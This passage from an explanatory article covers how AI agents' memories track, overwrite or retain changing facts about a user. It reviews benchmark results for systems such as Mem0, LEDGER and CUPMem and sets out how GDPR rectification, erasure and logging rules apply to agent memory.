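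MemoRepair was even more sensitive to missing links. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed available, and when they deleted 5%, 61.8% did. These figures are close to what one would expect if the software needed about 19 intact links to find each memory, since 1 − 0.99^19 is 17% and 1 − 0.95^19 is 62%. An agent whose memory contains long chains of summaries therefore needs a nearly perfect record of these links, especially if the same links guide erasure or the clean-up after an attack.

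Models don't reliably list their sources. In one group of MemTX tests, the agent copied private information into a shared summary without listing its source, then acted on the summary. MemTX and all eight alternatives failed every case in this group with every model.

Listing the sources that a model cites is not enough either. Suppose the agent counts Alice's restaurant visits and cites each one. A later visit may change the result, but the agent could not have cited it. In the MemShift tests, lineage built from citations missed 16.9% of changed facts after ordinary changes to the records and 32.4% after changes to definitions, mostly because of new records like this one.

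The software may also fail to detect that a premise has changed. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that rejoin a team after the others have changed its plans. The researchers distinguish explicit invalidation, such as a message that replaces one hotel with another, from implicit invalidation, as when a new destination makes a train recommendation useless without anyone mentioning the train. Their system, also called TRACE, uses a model to find later events that might undermine a memory and then check each suspected case. It had no consistent advantage with explicit changes. With implicit changes and a Qwen model, it scored 52.3%, against 30.0% for the researchers' own version of MemTX. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens.

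Recording too many links causes the opposite problem. If the software lists everything in the prompt as a reason for E3, correcting an unrelated note will withdraw E3. Xu and colleagues tested a memory that rechecked a fact whenever anything arrived from the same source, such as the calendar. It missed at most 0.6% of the changes but withdrew over 99% of the facts that had not changed. Tether withdrew 9.6% of the still-valid results because something they relied on had a newer version. After each unnecessary withdrawal, the result had to be checked again every time the agent needed it.

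### Actions that have already happened

A cascade can reach the record of an action without being able to undo the action. For a reversible action, MemTX only records that someone should reverse it. It also classifies tools as reversible or not in advance, although whether an action can be reversed may change over time. For example, a restaurant may accept cancellations until noon and charge for the table after that, but MemTX would treat the booking the same way before and after noon.

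MemTX therefore blocks irreversible actions while the agent has new entries that it hasn't yet checked and committed to memory. This doesn't help when a false tool result leads straight to an action, before there is any entry to check. That problem caused four of MemTX's six failures in a scripted run of 56 harder cases.

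## Do agents answer better when old facts are kept or overwritten?

Until April 2026, Mem0 let a language model overwrite stored memories. The model picked out possible facts from a conversation in one pass, then compared them with the stored ones in a second pass and chose ADD, UPDATE or DELETE. The company behind Mem0 then removed the second pass. The new version only adds facts and relies on search to rank the current ones first. In Alice's case, it would store "lives in Lille" next to "lives in Lyon".

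According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. In the company's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and an agent that has both facts can work out that "your old neighborhood" means New York. Removing the second pass, which made the updates and deletions, also cut the typical extraction time from about two seconds to one.

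Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for customers moving to the new version, reports that Mem0's score rose from 71.4 to 91.6 on LoCoMo, a test of recall over very long conversations. On LongMemEval, a set of questions about a history of dozens of chats, it rose from 67.8 to 93.4. The announcement gives slightly higher final scores, 92.5 on LoCoMo and 94.4 on LongMemEval. It also reports a rise from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, which cover facts that have changed.

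These gains can't be credited to keeping old facts, because Mem0 changed its extraction and search at the same time. The new version matches keywords and names as well as meaning, which was all the old one searched by. It also stores what the agent said, which the old version often ignored. Questions about the agent's own statements improved the most, from 46.4 to 98.2. Isolating the effect of keeping old facts would require running the new extraction and search with and without overwriting, and Mem0 reports no such test.

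The new version did less well on BEAM, a benchmark with histories of one million and ten million tokens. On knowledge updates, it scored 65.0 at one million tokens and 75.0 at ten million, but on resolving contradictions it scored only 35.7 and 32.5. Resolving contradictions was the weakest of its ten categories at one million tokens. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old version, so it's unclear whether keeping old facts made contradictions harder to resolve.

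An outside test suggests that keeping old facts can cause problems. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* compares Mem0 2.0.2 with and without its language-model extraction. Extraction lowered the score by 30 to 90 points in five categories that test whether a system removes the right information. The paper traces the losses to the extraction prompt. When someone said one thing and later another, the model usually linked the two statements and kept both.

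### Lost, wrongly retrieved or wrongly used

If Alice's agent gives a wrong answer on day 25 about her home, the error could have arisen in the store, the search or the model's reading of the prompt.

| What went wrong | Example | Where an investigator would see it |
|---|---|---|
| The memory lost the old fact | Asked where Alice lived on day 10, the agent answers Lille | "Lyon" is missing from the store |
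| The search returned the old fact by mistake | Asked for dinner near home, the agent suggests Lyon | The store contains both cities, but the prompt contains only Lyon |
| The model used the old fact wrongly | Asked for dinner near home, the agent suggests Lyon | The prompt contains both cities |

Overwriting causes losses but leaves no old fact to retrieve or misuse. Keeping everything prevents losses but makes the other two errors possible.

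### What overwriting loses

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI alongside a memory in which a language model rewrote entries in place. The model found every entry that a change had directly made outdated, but answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. It made most of its 58 errors on these questions because it had overwritten the earlier value.

Rewriting can also erase facts that have not changed. *User as Code* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it knows about a user as program code. When a model rewrote the code after each session, it dropped earlier facts. This version scored about 66% on 300 LoCoMo questions, while a plain append-only list of facts scored 75.7%. The best version kept the list and periodically reorganised it into code. It scored 78.0% on the same questions. On 40 separate service scenarios, it scored 67.5%, compared with 37.5% for the list alone.

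*AtomMem* (2026) isolates the update rule more cleanly because every variant started from the same extracted facts. One variant rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it (959 rewrites), and another did so only when new information contradicted it (301 rewrites). The variant that rewrote more often scored worse on every reported measure. If Alice mentions that her flat in Lyon is near the station, the agent should therefore store a new fact and leave "lives in Lyon" unchanged.

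However, the best memory is not always one that keeps everything in view. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines agents that write down lessons from past tasks. GPT-5.4 worked through a series of ARC-AGI tasks, which are abstract reasoning puzzles, under four rules for its notes:

| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite | 43.2% |
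| Only add, with the old notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Only add, with the old notes hidden | 70.0% |

Forbidding rewrites helped a little, but hiding the old notes while the model wrote new ones helped much more. The old notes had apparently been distorting the new ones.

### Old and new facts in the same prompt

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm an outdated fact in the prompt does. The study used 74 questions about facts that had changed once. For each question, the model read four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact took the place of one unrelated statement.

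| Model | Without the outdated fact | With the outdated fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

In all 50 cases where the swap turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. The search could not have caused these errors, since the current fact was in every prompt. In a separate test with Qwen2.5, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the current fact was always included.

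The effect may be smaller for personal facts. Many of the updates contradict common knowledge. For example, one changes the writer of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais, which is correct, to Thomas Kyd. A model may therefore answer with the old value because it learned that value in training, which can't happen with Alice's address. Both models are also small.

Facts that change many times cause more trouble. In people, earlier learning can disrupt memory of newer information, which psychologists call proactive interference. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models for it with a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform". Each category took up to 400 successive values, and the model had to give the last one for each category. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling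 lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category, though at the highest numbers of updates models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

To rule out text length as the cause, Wang and Sun held it constant and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two categories but less than 5% of the time with 46.

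With 100 updates per category, telling the model to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. The researchers got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the assistant had already answered a question about the earlier values, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But this method makes the model disregard everything before the fake exchange, including facts that still hold.

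In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the experiment with 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and also asked for the first value of each category. On average, the models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time when each category had three values, but only 3% of the time when each had 300. They remembered the first value better, with 96% accuracy at 50 values and 25% at 300. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

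The models differed widely. The researchers combined accuracy at all levels into a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus largely avoids interference from old values, but making models larger may not be enough to achieve this. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relation between a model's size and its recall of the latest value.

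An agent that tracks Alice's calendar or a project's status could collect hundreds of values for one attribute, though her address would change far less often. If the prompt included only current values, the model wouldn't have to pick out the latest one.

### Noticing that a memory no longer holds

In these experiments, it is obvious which statements are about the same thing, but in everyday conversation it is less obvious. In one scenario from STALE, by Chao and colleagues, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it makes the first a poor basis for this week's travel plans.

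Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumed that it did, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan. The third asked for help without mentioning either fact, such as a commute plan for the week. These are the shares of correct answers:

| System | Direct question | Question with an outdated assumption | Request for help | Overall |
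|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| Mem0 | 10.3% | 0.5% | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but rarely objected when the user took the same fact for granted. This is a serious weakness for an assistant, because people often build assumptions into their requests. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% when it read the conversations without a memory system, and did no better with Mem0.

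The researchers examined the failures of LightMem, the best existing memory system they tested. When a question assumed an outdated fact, LightMem's search found the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99.0% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began earlier, when LightMem stored the new message. The old entry was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

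A system that can overwrite facts may therefore still keep outdated ones. *MINTEval* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two systems that can insert, modify and delete entries. Insertions made up 87.6% of operations in one and 65.9% in the other, partly because the models did not recognise that new information changed an existing entry.

CUPMem, the researchers' own system, also uses GPT-4o-mini, but it checks old memories whenever new evidence arrives. It checks more than the attribute that changed, so news of a broken leg can lead it to re-examine a cycling routine. It then keeps each memory, replaces it, marks it stale or marks the current value as unknown. Stale memories remain in the store as history, but the model can't use them as current facts. This approach helped most with outdated assumptions. CUPMem was much weaker than Gemini at requests for help, so marking a fact as stale doesn't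 ensure that the model draws the right practical conclusion.

The newest statement isn't always the right one. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested six memory systems on simulated conversations with 12 users, averaging about 204,000 tokens per user. Some facts really changed. Others were stable, but a later message contradicted them falsely. A third group consisted of preferences that depend on the situation, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The table gives the share of correct answers:

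| System | Changed facts | Stable facts with a later false statement | Preferences that depend on the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

LangMem was the best at tracking changes in preferences but the worst at remembering when each preference applied. If a user drinks coffee at some times and milk at others, an agent that treats every difference as a change would wrongly conclude that the user had switched from coffee to milk.

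Tao and colleagues also checked whether the right memory was among the top three search results. For changed facts, LangMem retrieved it 78.4% of the time but answered correctly only 49.7% of the time, so the model often misused what it had read. Mem0 retrieved it only 20.0% of the time, so most of its errors occurred because the right memory was missing from the results. Across most systems and types of conflict, missing memories caused more errors than misused ones.

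When a search misses a memory, retrieving more results can help show whether the memory was lost or just ranked too low. Letta found the right memory much more often with five results instead of two. But with five, Memobase found no more of the preferences that depend on the situation, which suggests that it had not stored them in a usable form.

Sometimes neither statement is clearly newer or more reliable. *MoM* (2026) describes a test with 140 cases in which two reports place the same object in different locations and a later check resolves the conflict. A store that kept the raw reports detected the conflict 96.4% of the time, but after the check it led to the right answer only 57.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for a memory that marked the conflict and later recorded its resolution. A memory that always kept the last report never recorded the conflict. The agent should therefore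 add its decision to the log, as it did with E7, so that the model doesn't have to settle the same conflict for every question.

### LEDGER: fixed rules for what is current

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, divide the work differently. In their system, a language model extracts facts and matches questions to them, but fixed rules decide which value is current. LEDGER gives each property, such as a user's home, its own list of dated values. It also ranks the sources. User messages, tool results and code changes have a trust level of 3, documents have 2, and the agent's own messages and tool calls have 1. Each new fact triggers one of five rules:

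| Rule | When it applies | What LEDGER does |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | the value matches the current one | adds the new source and keeps the higher trust level |
| Supersede | the value differs and its source is at least as trusted | gives the old value an end date and starts the new one |
| Dispute | the value differs and its source is less trusted | keeps it for audits but never shows it to the model |
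| Introduce | there is no current value and the trust level is 2 or 3 | makes the value current |
| Hold | there is no current value and the trust level is 1 | waits for a trusted source to confirm it |

E6 would supersede E1. If the agent had only guessed that Alice was vegetarian, LEDGER would hold the guess. But the menu came in a message from Alice, so if the extraction model misread it, LEDGER could treat the mistake as her statement. LEDGER would also accept E5, because a document may introduce a value where there is none. The researchers tried requiring a trust level of 3 to introduce values, which lost nine correct answers and fixed no wrong ones. However, their test data included outdated documents but no attackers.

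LEDGER also assumes that a change happens when someone reports it. It doesn't store valid time and recording time separately, so it couldn't use Alice's later remark that she moved on day 15.

An extended version, LEDGER+EP, can also search the original messages. In fallback mode, it searches them only when LEDGER returns no fact. In augment mode, it always adds messages after the facts.

Islam and colleagues generated histories in which several users work with a coding agent. Each user runs services whose properties, such as the database or staging host, change over 48 sessions. The researchers tested whether the agent could give current and past values, whether an unreliable source had displaced the user's statement, and whether the agent declined to answer when it had no valid information. GPT-4.1 mini answered the questions for every type of memory. With full history, which the researchers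 call full replay, it read the whole past conversation with each question. With message search, it read the five messages that best matched the question's keywords.

| Memory | Correct answers, development histories | Correct answers, held-out histories | Development questions with a wrong value in the prompt (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER+EP, augment | 94.4% | 91.8% | 193 |
| LEDGER+EP, fallback | 94.3% | 91.1% | 16 |
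| LEDGER | 90.9% | 88.2% | 4 |
| Full history | 82.1% | 83.3% | 249 |
| Message search | 74.8% | 78.5% | 195 |
| Mem0 1.0.11 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 107 |
| No memory | 29.5% | 29.4% | 0 |

A value counts as wrong here if it was outdated, came from a later date than the question asked about, or came from a source that should not have been believed. The researchers designed LEDGER while looking at its failures on the development histories, and ran it on the held-out histories only once, at the end. Fallback mode's lead over full history shrank from 12.2 points on the development histories to 7.8 on the held-out ones, so the held-out figures are the fairer comparison.

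Mem0 1.0.11, an older release that overwrites facts, correctly answered only 27 of 93 questions about the past, compared with 69 for LEDGER and 74 with the full history. For another 27, Mem0 gave a value from after the date in question. LEDGER's errors on questions about the past occurred mostly because its extraction had missed the first mention of a fact. The systems extract and search for facts differently, so overwriting may not explain the whole gap.

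The full history kept every fact, but the model reading it still gave 65 answers that contained a wrong value. In 45 of them, it used an outdated document or the agent's own guess instead of what the user had said. On questions that tested for this mistake directly, it was right 31 times out of 67, while LEDGER was right 62 times.

This problem grew over time. In a 540-day simulation, accuracy with the full history fell from 89.4% to 70.5%, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%. The history was only about 4,400 tokens at the end, so it easily fit in the context window, but the share of prompts with a wrong value had risen from 29% to 55%. Mem0's accuracy fell from 78.3% to around 60%, even though its store stayed small.

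When a user describes a fact to forget without pointing to a particular message, LEDGER erases every value of the property and leaves a tombstone. LEDGER+EP also removes related messages. Neither version put a deleted value in a prompt. With the full history, deleted values reached the model for 46 questions, but it repeated them in only 4 answers. With Mem0, they appeared in 18 prompts and 17 answers. The test did not connect Mem0's delete function to requests of this kind, so the Mem0 result applies only to this set-up. LEDGER's deletion does not reach older snapshots, cached answers or logs of earlier runs.

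On 210 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark the researchers did not design, LEDGER+EP in augment mode tied with the full history at 74.8%, using about 1,100 tokens per question instead of 108,000. With so few questions, either could actually be about six points better. Mem0 scored 71.0%. LEDGER without the original messages scored 41.0%, because most questions concern a single detail that it had not stored as a fact.

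The results on knowledge-update questions do not favour LEDGER either. The full history scored 90%, augment mode 87% and Mem0 83%, but each category had 30 questions, so the first two were one question apart. Mem0's old design was not far behind on questions about the current value of a changed fact, and its clearest weakness was on questions about the past.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their coding histories rank sources the same way LEDGER does, so the results measure how well a memory applies that ranking, not whether the ranking is right. Templates supplied the wording, and every simulated user reported changes as soon as they happened. The agent only answered questions, so the test does not show whether it would write better code with this memory. The researchers also did not test Mem0's add-only version, so they can't say whether Mem0 was right to stop overwriting.

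## What does data protection law require of an agent's memory?

Alice lives in France, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may store about her and for how long. It applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether true or false. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. All six of the agent's entries meet that test, including E3, which is worded as an instruction to the agent but affects which restaurants Alice hears about.

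These provisions matter most for a memory:

| Article | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date | use Lille as Alice's home after day 20 |
| 5(1)(e), storage limitation | keep identifiable data only as long as the purpose requires | set an end date for records of old bookings |
| 16, rectification | correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | stop treating Alice as a vegetarian |
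| 17, erasure | erase data on request if one of the listed grounds applies | remove the door code |
| 18, restriction | store disputed data but stop using them | keep E2 out of prompts while checking Alice's complaint |
| 19, notification | tell recipients about a correction, erasure or restriction | tell a restaurant that Alice eats meat |

The company normally has one month to respond to a request. The duties in Article 5 apply even if Alice never complains. In March 2024, as the news service Agence Europe reported, the EU court ruled that a regulator can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data even if the person concerned has not asked for it.

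### Who is responsible for the memory?

The GDPR places these duties mainly on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The agent can't be either, because it is neither a person nor an organisation.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends working out who is a controller and who is a processor by imagining that people did the agent's work. If Alice's employer uses an agent to book business trips, the employer is the controller, just as it would be if an office assistant made the bookings. If another company supplies the agent as a service, that company is a processor, as a hired travel agency would be. A company that hosts the language model is also a processor if the agent sends it personal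 data for the task.

If Alice subscribes to a personal agent herself, the provider usually decides what the agent remembers and for how long, so the provider is likely the controller of that memory. If she runs an agent such as OpenClaw on her own computer for purely private purposes, the GDPR's household exemption frees her from these duties, but it doesn't cover the companies whose models and tools she uses.

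A processor that starts using Alice's entries for its own purposes, such as training a model, becomes a controller for that use. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy, however autonomous those agents are, according to Slaughter and May's summary, *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*.

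### A true record of a false belief

When Alice complains about meatless suggestions on day 22, the agent adds E7, "Withdraw E2". Two judgments on the right to rectification suggest that the company often does not also have to change E2 in the log, because the courts judged accuracy by the purpose of the data.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book examination four times and asked to see his script. The accountancy institute refused because, it said, the script was not personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and held that candidates have rights of access and rectification over both their answers and the examiner's comments. But these rights did not let Nowak replace wrong answers with right ones. The institute had collected the answers to find out what he knew at the time, and his mistakes were part of that information.

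The judges also said that a script would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute had mixed up two candidates' answers, lost some pages, or recorded comments that did not reflect the examiner's assessment. The case arose under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR also ties accuracy to purpose.

E2 is inaccurate as a basis for choosing restaurants, so the agent must stop using it for that. But it is an accurate record of what the agent believed when it booked a table on day 10, and changing it to "Alice eats meat" would make that record false. Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)* compares such records to the minutes of a meeting, which should show what someone said even if it was untrue. If the log listed E2 as Alice's own statement, however, it would be wrong even as history, just as an exam script would be if it were filed under another candidate's name.

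In the second case, Deldits, the same test required a change to the record. A refugee obtained asylum in Hungary in 2014 with medical certificates stating that his gender identity was male, but the authorities registered him as female. They later refused to correct the entry because he had not provided proof of surgery. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), the Hungarian court had to judge accuracy by the purpose of the register. If the purpose was to identify him, the entry should apparently reflect the gender he lived in. The authorities could ask for evidence he could reasonably be expected to provide, but not for proof of surgery.

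The entry in that register was wrong from the start, as E2 was. But people would consult the register to find out who the refugee was, whereas an investigator would consult the log to find out what the agent had believed. To rely on this difference, the company must keep the two uses separate. As long as a search can put E2 into a prompt as a fact about Alice, the company is using false data to choose her restaurants.

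Neither judgment concerned an agent, and accuracy alone doesn't make it lawful to keep a record. The company still needs a legal basis and a purpose that requires this entry. Under the Nowak judgment, candidates may have a right to have their examination answers destroyed once nobody can challenge the result, because the answers then lose their value as evidence. By the same reasoning, the company should delete E2 from the log once nobody can dispute the bookings it influenced.

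### Correcting the agent's conclusions

Alice forwarded a genuine menu, and the agent misread it. If she could correct only the information the agent received, she could not correct the misreading.

Some lawyers nevertheless interpret the right to rectification that narrowly. In a case about credit scores, an adviser to the EU court wrote that people could use the right if the data behind a score were wrong, but did not mention the score itself. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have argued that data protection law doesn't let people rectify inferences, because inferences count as opinions. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, disagree, because Article 16 covers inaccurate personal data without distinguishing between data a company received and data it inferred, and the Nowak judgment extended the right to an examiner's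 comments. They accept that the right has limits. For example, the court did not let an applicant in an immigration case use it to change an official's legal analysis.

Häuselmann and Custers think that proof will be harder. They conclude from earlier case law that a person must provide objectively verifiable evidence for the data that should replace the current entry. That is easy with a date of birth but impossible with a prediction such as "Alice will probably move again next year". They wrote before the Deldits judgment, which set a slightly different requirement. The person may have to provide evidence that the existing data are inaccurate, according to the judgment as quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a case summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency. Alice would therefore need to show that E2 is wrong, but not what she eats instead. Her own word should normally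 be enough, because the company's only evidence is one misread menu.

People also can't correct an inference they don't know about. Alice noticed the effects of E2 but has never seen E3. Häuselmann and Custers note that companies often treat inferences as trade secrets and withhold them even when someone asks for access. Article 5 partly makes up for this by requiring the controller to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data and to be able to demonstrate that it has done so. Once the company knows that E2 is false, it would struggle to justify waiting for Alice to name each entry the agent derived from it.

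If an entry is incomplete, Article 16 also lets Alice add a supplementary statement. She could ask the company to attach her explanation to E2, so that anyone who reads the entry learns it was a mistake. Häuselmann and Custers point out that such a statement completes data but doesn't correct them. The statement would therefore not be enough if the agent kept using E2.

### Erasing the door code

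E4 is accurate, so a correction can't help Alice. She needs one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17. According to *Right of deletion*, a page by Spain's tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), these include that the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for, and that the person has withdrawn the consent on which storage depended. If the agent stored the code to arrange deliveries and Alice no longer wants it to arrange them, at least one of these grounds probably applies.

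Article 17 also has exceptions. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists several, including freedom of expression, public health and compliance with a legal obligation. The consultancy DATUREX reproduces another, which covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. If a burglar had used the code and Alice were suing the company, the company might need to keep the message as evidence. Wanting complete records in case of some future lawsuit would be a much weaker argument, because the exception applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary.

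Telling the agent to ignore the code would not be enough. The AEPD distinguishes switching off stored memory from prompting the agent to disregard it. Marking E4 as superseded has the same weakness as the prompt.

The company must also notify every recipient of the code about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the agent gave "4471" to a courier on day 6, the company must tell the courier. Lineage inside the memory doesn't show who received the code, so the company needs a record of what the agent sent to outside services. That record should identify the courier and the deleted entry without repeating the code, or it would become another copy to erase.

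### What the blockchain guidelines mean for an agent's log

European regulators have considered how these rights apply to records designed never to change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* on 7 July 2026. The guidelines deal mainly with records of which several participants hold copies, so that one participant can't change an entry without the others noticing.

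A single company usually controls an agent's log. Even if the log uses a blockchain, part of the EDPB's guidelines does not apply to chains that one organisation creates and controls for itself. The guidelines are therefore relevant to agent logs mainly by analogy, though the EDPB still expects an organisation with its own chain to assess whether it needs a blockchain for personal data.

The blockchain analogy does not help the company, because the company controls every copy of Alice's log. Deleting an entry from a shared blockchain is hard because every participant would have to change or delete its copy. If the company has designed the log so that deletion is impossible, the EDPB would not accept this as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. The Board had already taken that position in a 2024 report on ChatGPT. Alice's consent to a permanent log would not help the company either, since neither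 consent nor a technical choice can restrict her rights.

The guidelines also base the retention period on the purpose of the data, not on how long the blockchain exists. If that period is shorter than the life of the chain, an organisation should not write personal data to the chain unless it can later prevent anyone from identifying the person. An organisation that wants to keep data for the whole life of the chain must justify and document this. For an agent, the possibility of a future investigation would be a poor justification for keeping every message Alice ever sends. A period based on how long people can dispute a booking would be easier to defend.

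The EDPB warns that an organisation may have to delete the entire blockchain if nobody planned for deletion. For Alice's agent, this would mean losing the history of E2 to delete the door code in E4. The guidelines therefore recommend keeping personal data outside the chain. They also discuss encrypting the data and later destroying the key, though encrypted personal data are still personal data.

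For corrections, the guidelines are closer to event sourcing. In some cases, an organisation can satisfy the right to rectification by adding a later transaction that cancels an earlier one but leaves it visible, as E7 does to E2. In other cases, rectification requires erasure. The EDPB doesn't give a test for deciding which applies, but the Nowak judgment suggests one. A later entry can be enough if the old one still serves a purpose as history and nobody uses it as a current fact. If the agent had wrongly recorded that Alice had a serious illness, and the note had never influenced an action, there would be little reason to keep it beside its correction.

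The guidelines also call for particular care before data are written to the chain, because the data are hard to correct afterwards. This is a serious problem for agents that store everything they extract, because extraction often goes wrong, as the *HaluMem* tests showed. A developer could keep extracted facts in editable storage until the agent has checked them, but the record of what the agent believed in the meantime would be less complete.

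### Regulators' advice on agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance applies data protection law directly to agents. It distinguishes the working memory that an agent uses for its tasks from the logs that people use to supervise it. A company must design both so that people can exercise their rights of access, rectification, erasure, restriction and objection.

The AEPD wants working memory to be up to date and free of contradictions, particularly if the agent draws conclusions or makes decisions about people. The six entries about Alice would fail that test if the agent used them directly, because E1 and E6 give different homes. A current view that contains only Lille could pass, even though both messages remain in the log.

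Logs can protect people by making an agent's actions traceable, but the AEPD warns that they can turn into excessive surveillance. The risk grows when one language model serves several departments of a company, because its log may collect every department's prompts. The AEPD therefore recommends that a shared model log only the source and type of each request. The contents can go in a separate log for each activity, with its own retention period. If Alice asks the company to erase her data, it then has fewer places to search.

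This advice conflicts with recorders that centralise everything. ActiveGraph, for example, saves the model's answers so that it can replay a run. A company could still use it for a single activity, but a shared log of every prompt and answer would be hard to reconcile with the AEPD's approach. The AEPD does recommend keeping detailed lineage that records where data came from, who changed them and when, and for what purpose, partly so that people can exercise their rights.

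The AEPD also recommends separating memory by task, case and user. In one example, an agent stores a customer's complaint to handle similar complaints better. The company should ask whether the agent needs the earlier customer's personal data for this, or only the lesson from the case. Separating Alice's entries from other users' would let the company erase hers without changing theirs.

The UK regulator, the ICO, raised similar concerns in a January report. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO expects complex data flows to make it difficult to find or amend one person's data, and warns that inaccurate information could spread between tools, databases and other agents. On its own page about the report, the ICO also lists agents that manage privacy among the technology's possible benefits. Such an agent could help find copies of the door code, but it would need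 broad access to the data it was meant to protect.

### When the law requires a log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers of these systems and the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, including data protection law in particular, provides otherwise.

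An agent that recommends restaurants would not normally be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants generally would. These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most high-risk rules were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

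Suppose an applicant asks a company to erase her data in 2028, two months after an agent screened her application. The company can refuse to erase the logs that the AI Act requires it to keep, because Article 17 of the GDPR has an exception for legal obligations under EU or national law. But the exception covers only data that the company needs to meet the obligation. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a record of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, not of every private detail that an applicant mentions. The company can't use the AI Act's logging rules to refuse a request before December 2027, though it may have other legal reasons to keep the data.

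Other laws require longer retention. The EDPB cites, for example, EU anti-money-laundering rules, which require companies to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. A bank's agent may therefore have to erase one remark by a customer and keep another from the same conversation.

### The order to preserve deleted chats

A court can also stop a company from deleting data. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order explicitly included conversations users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

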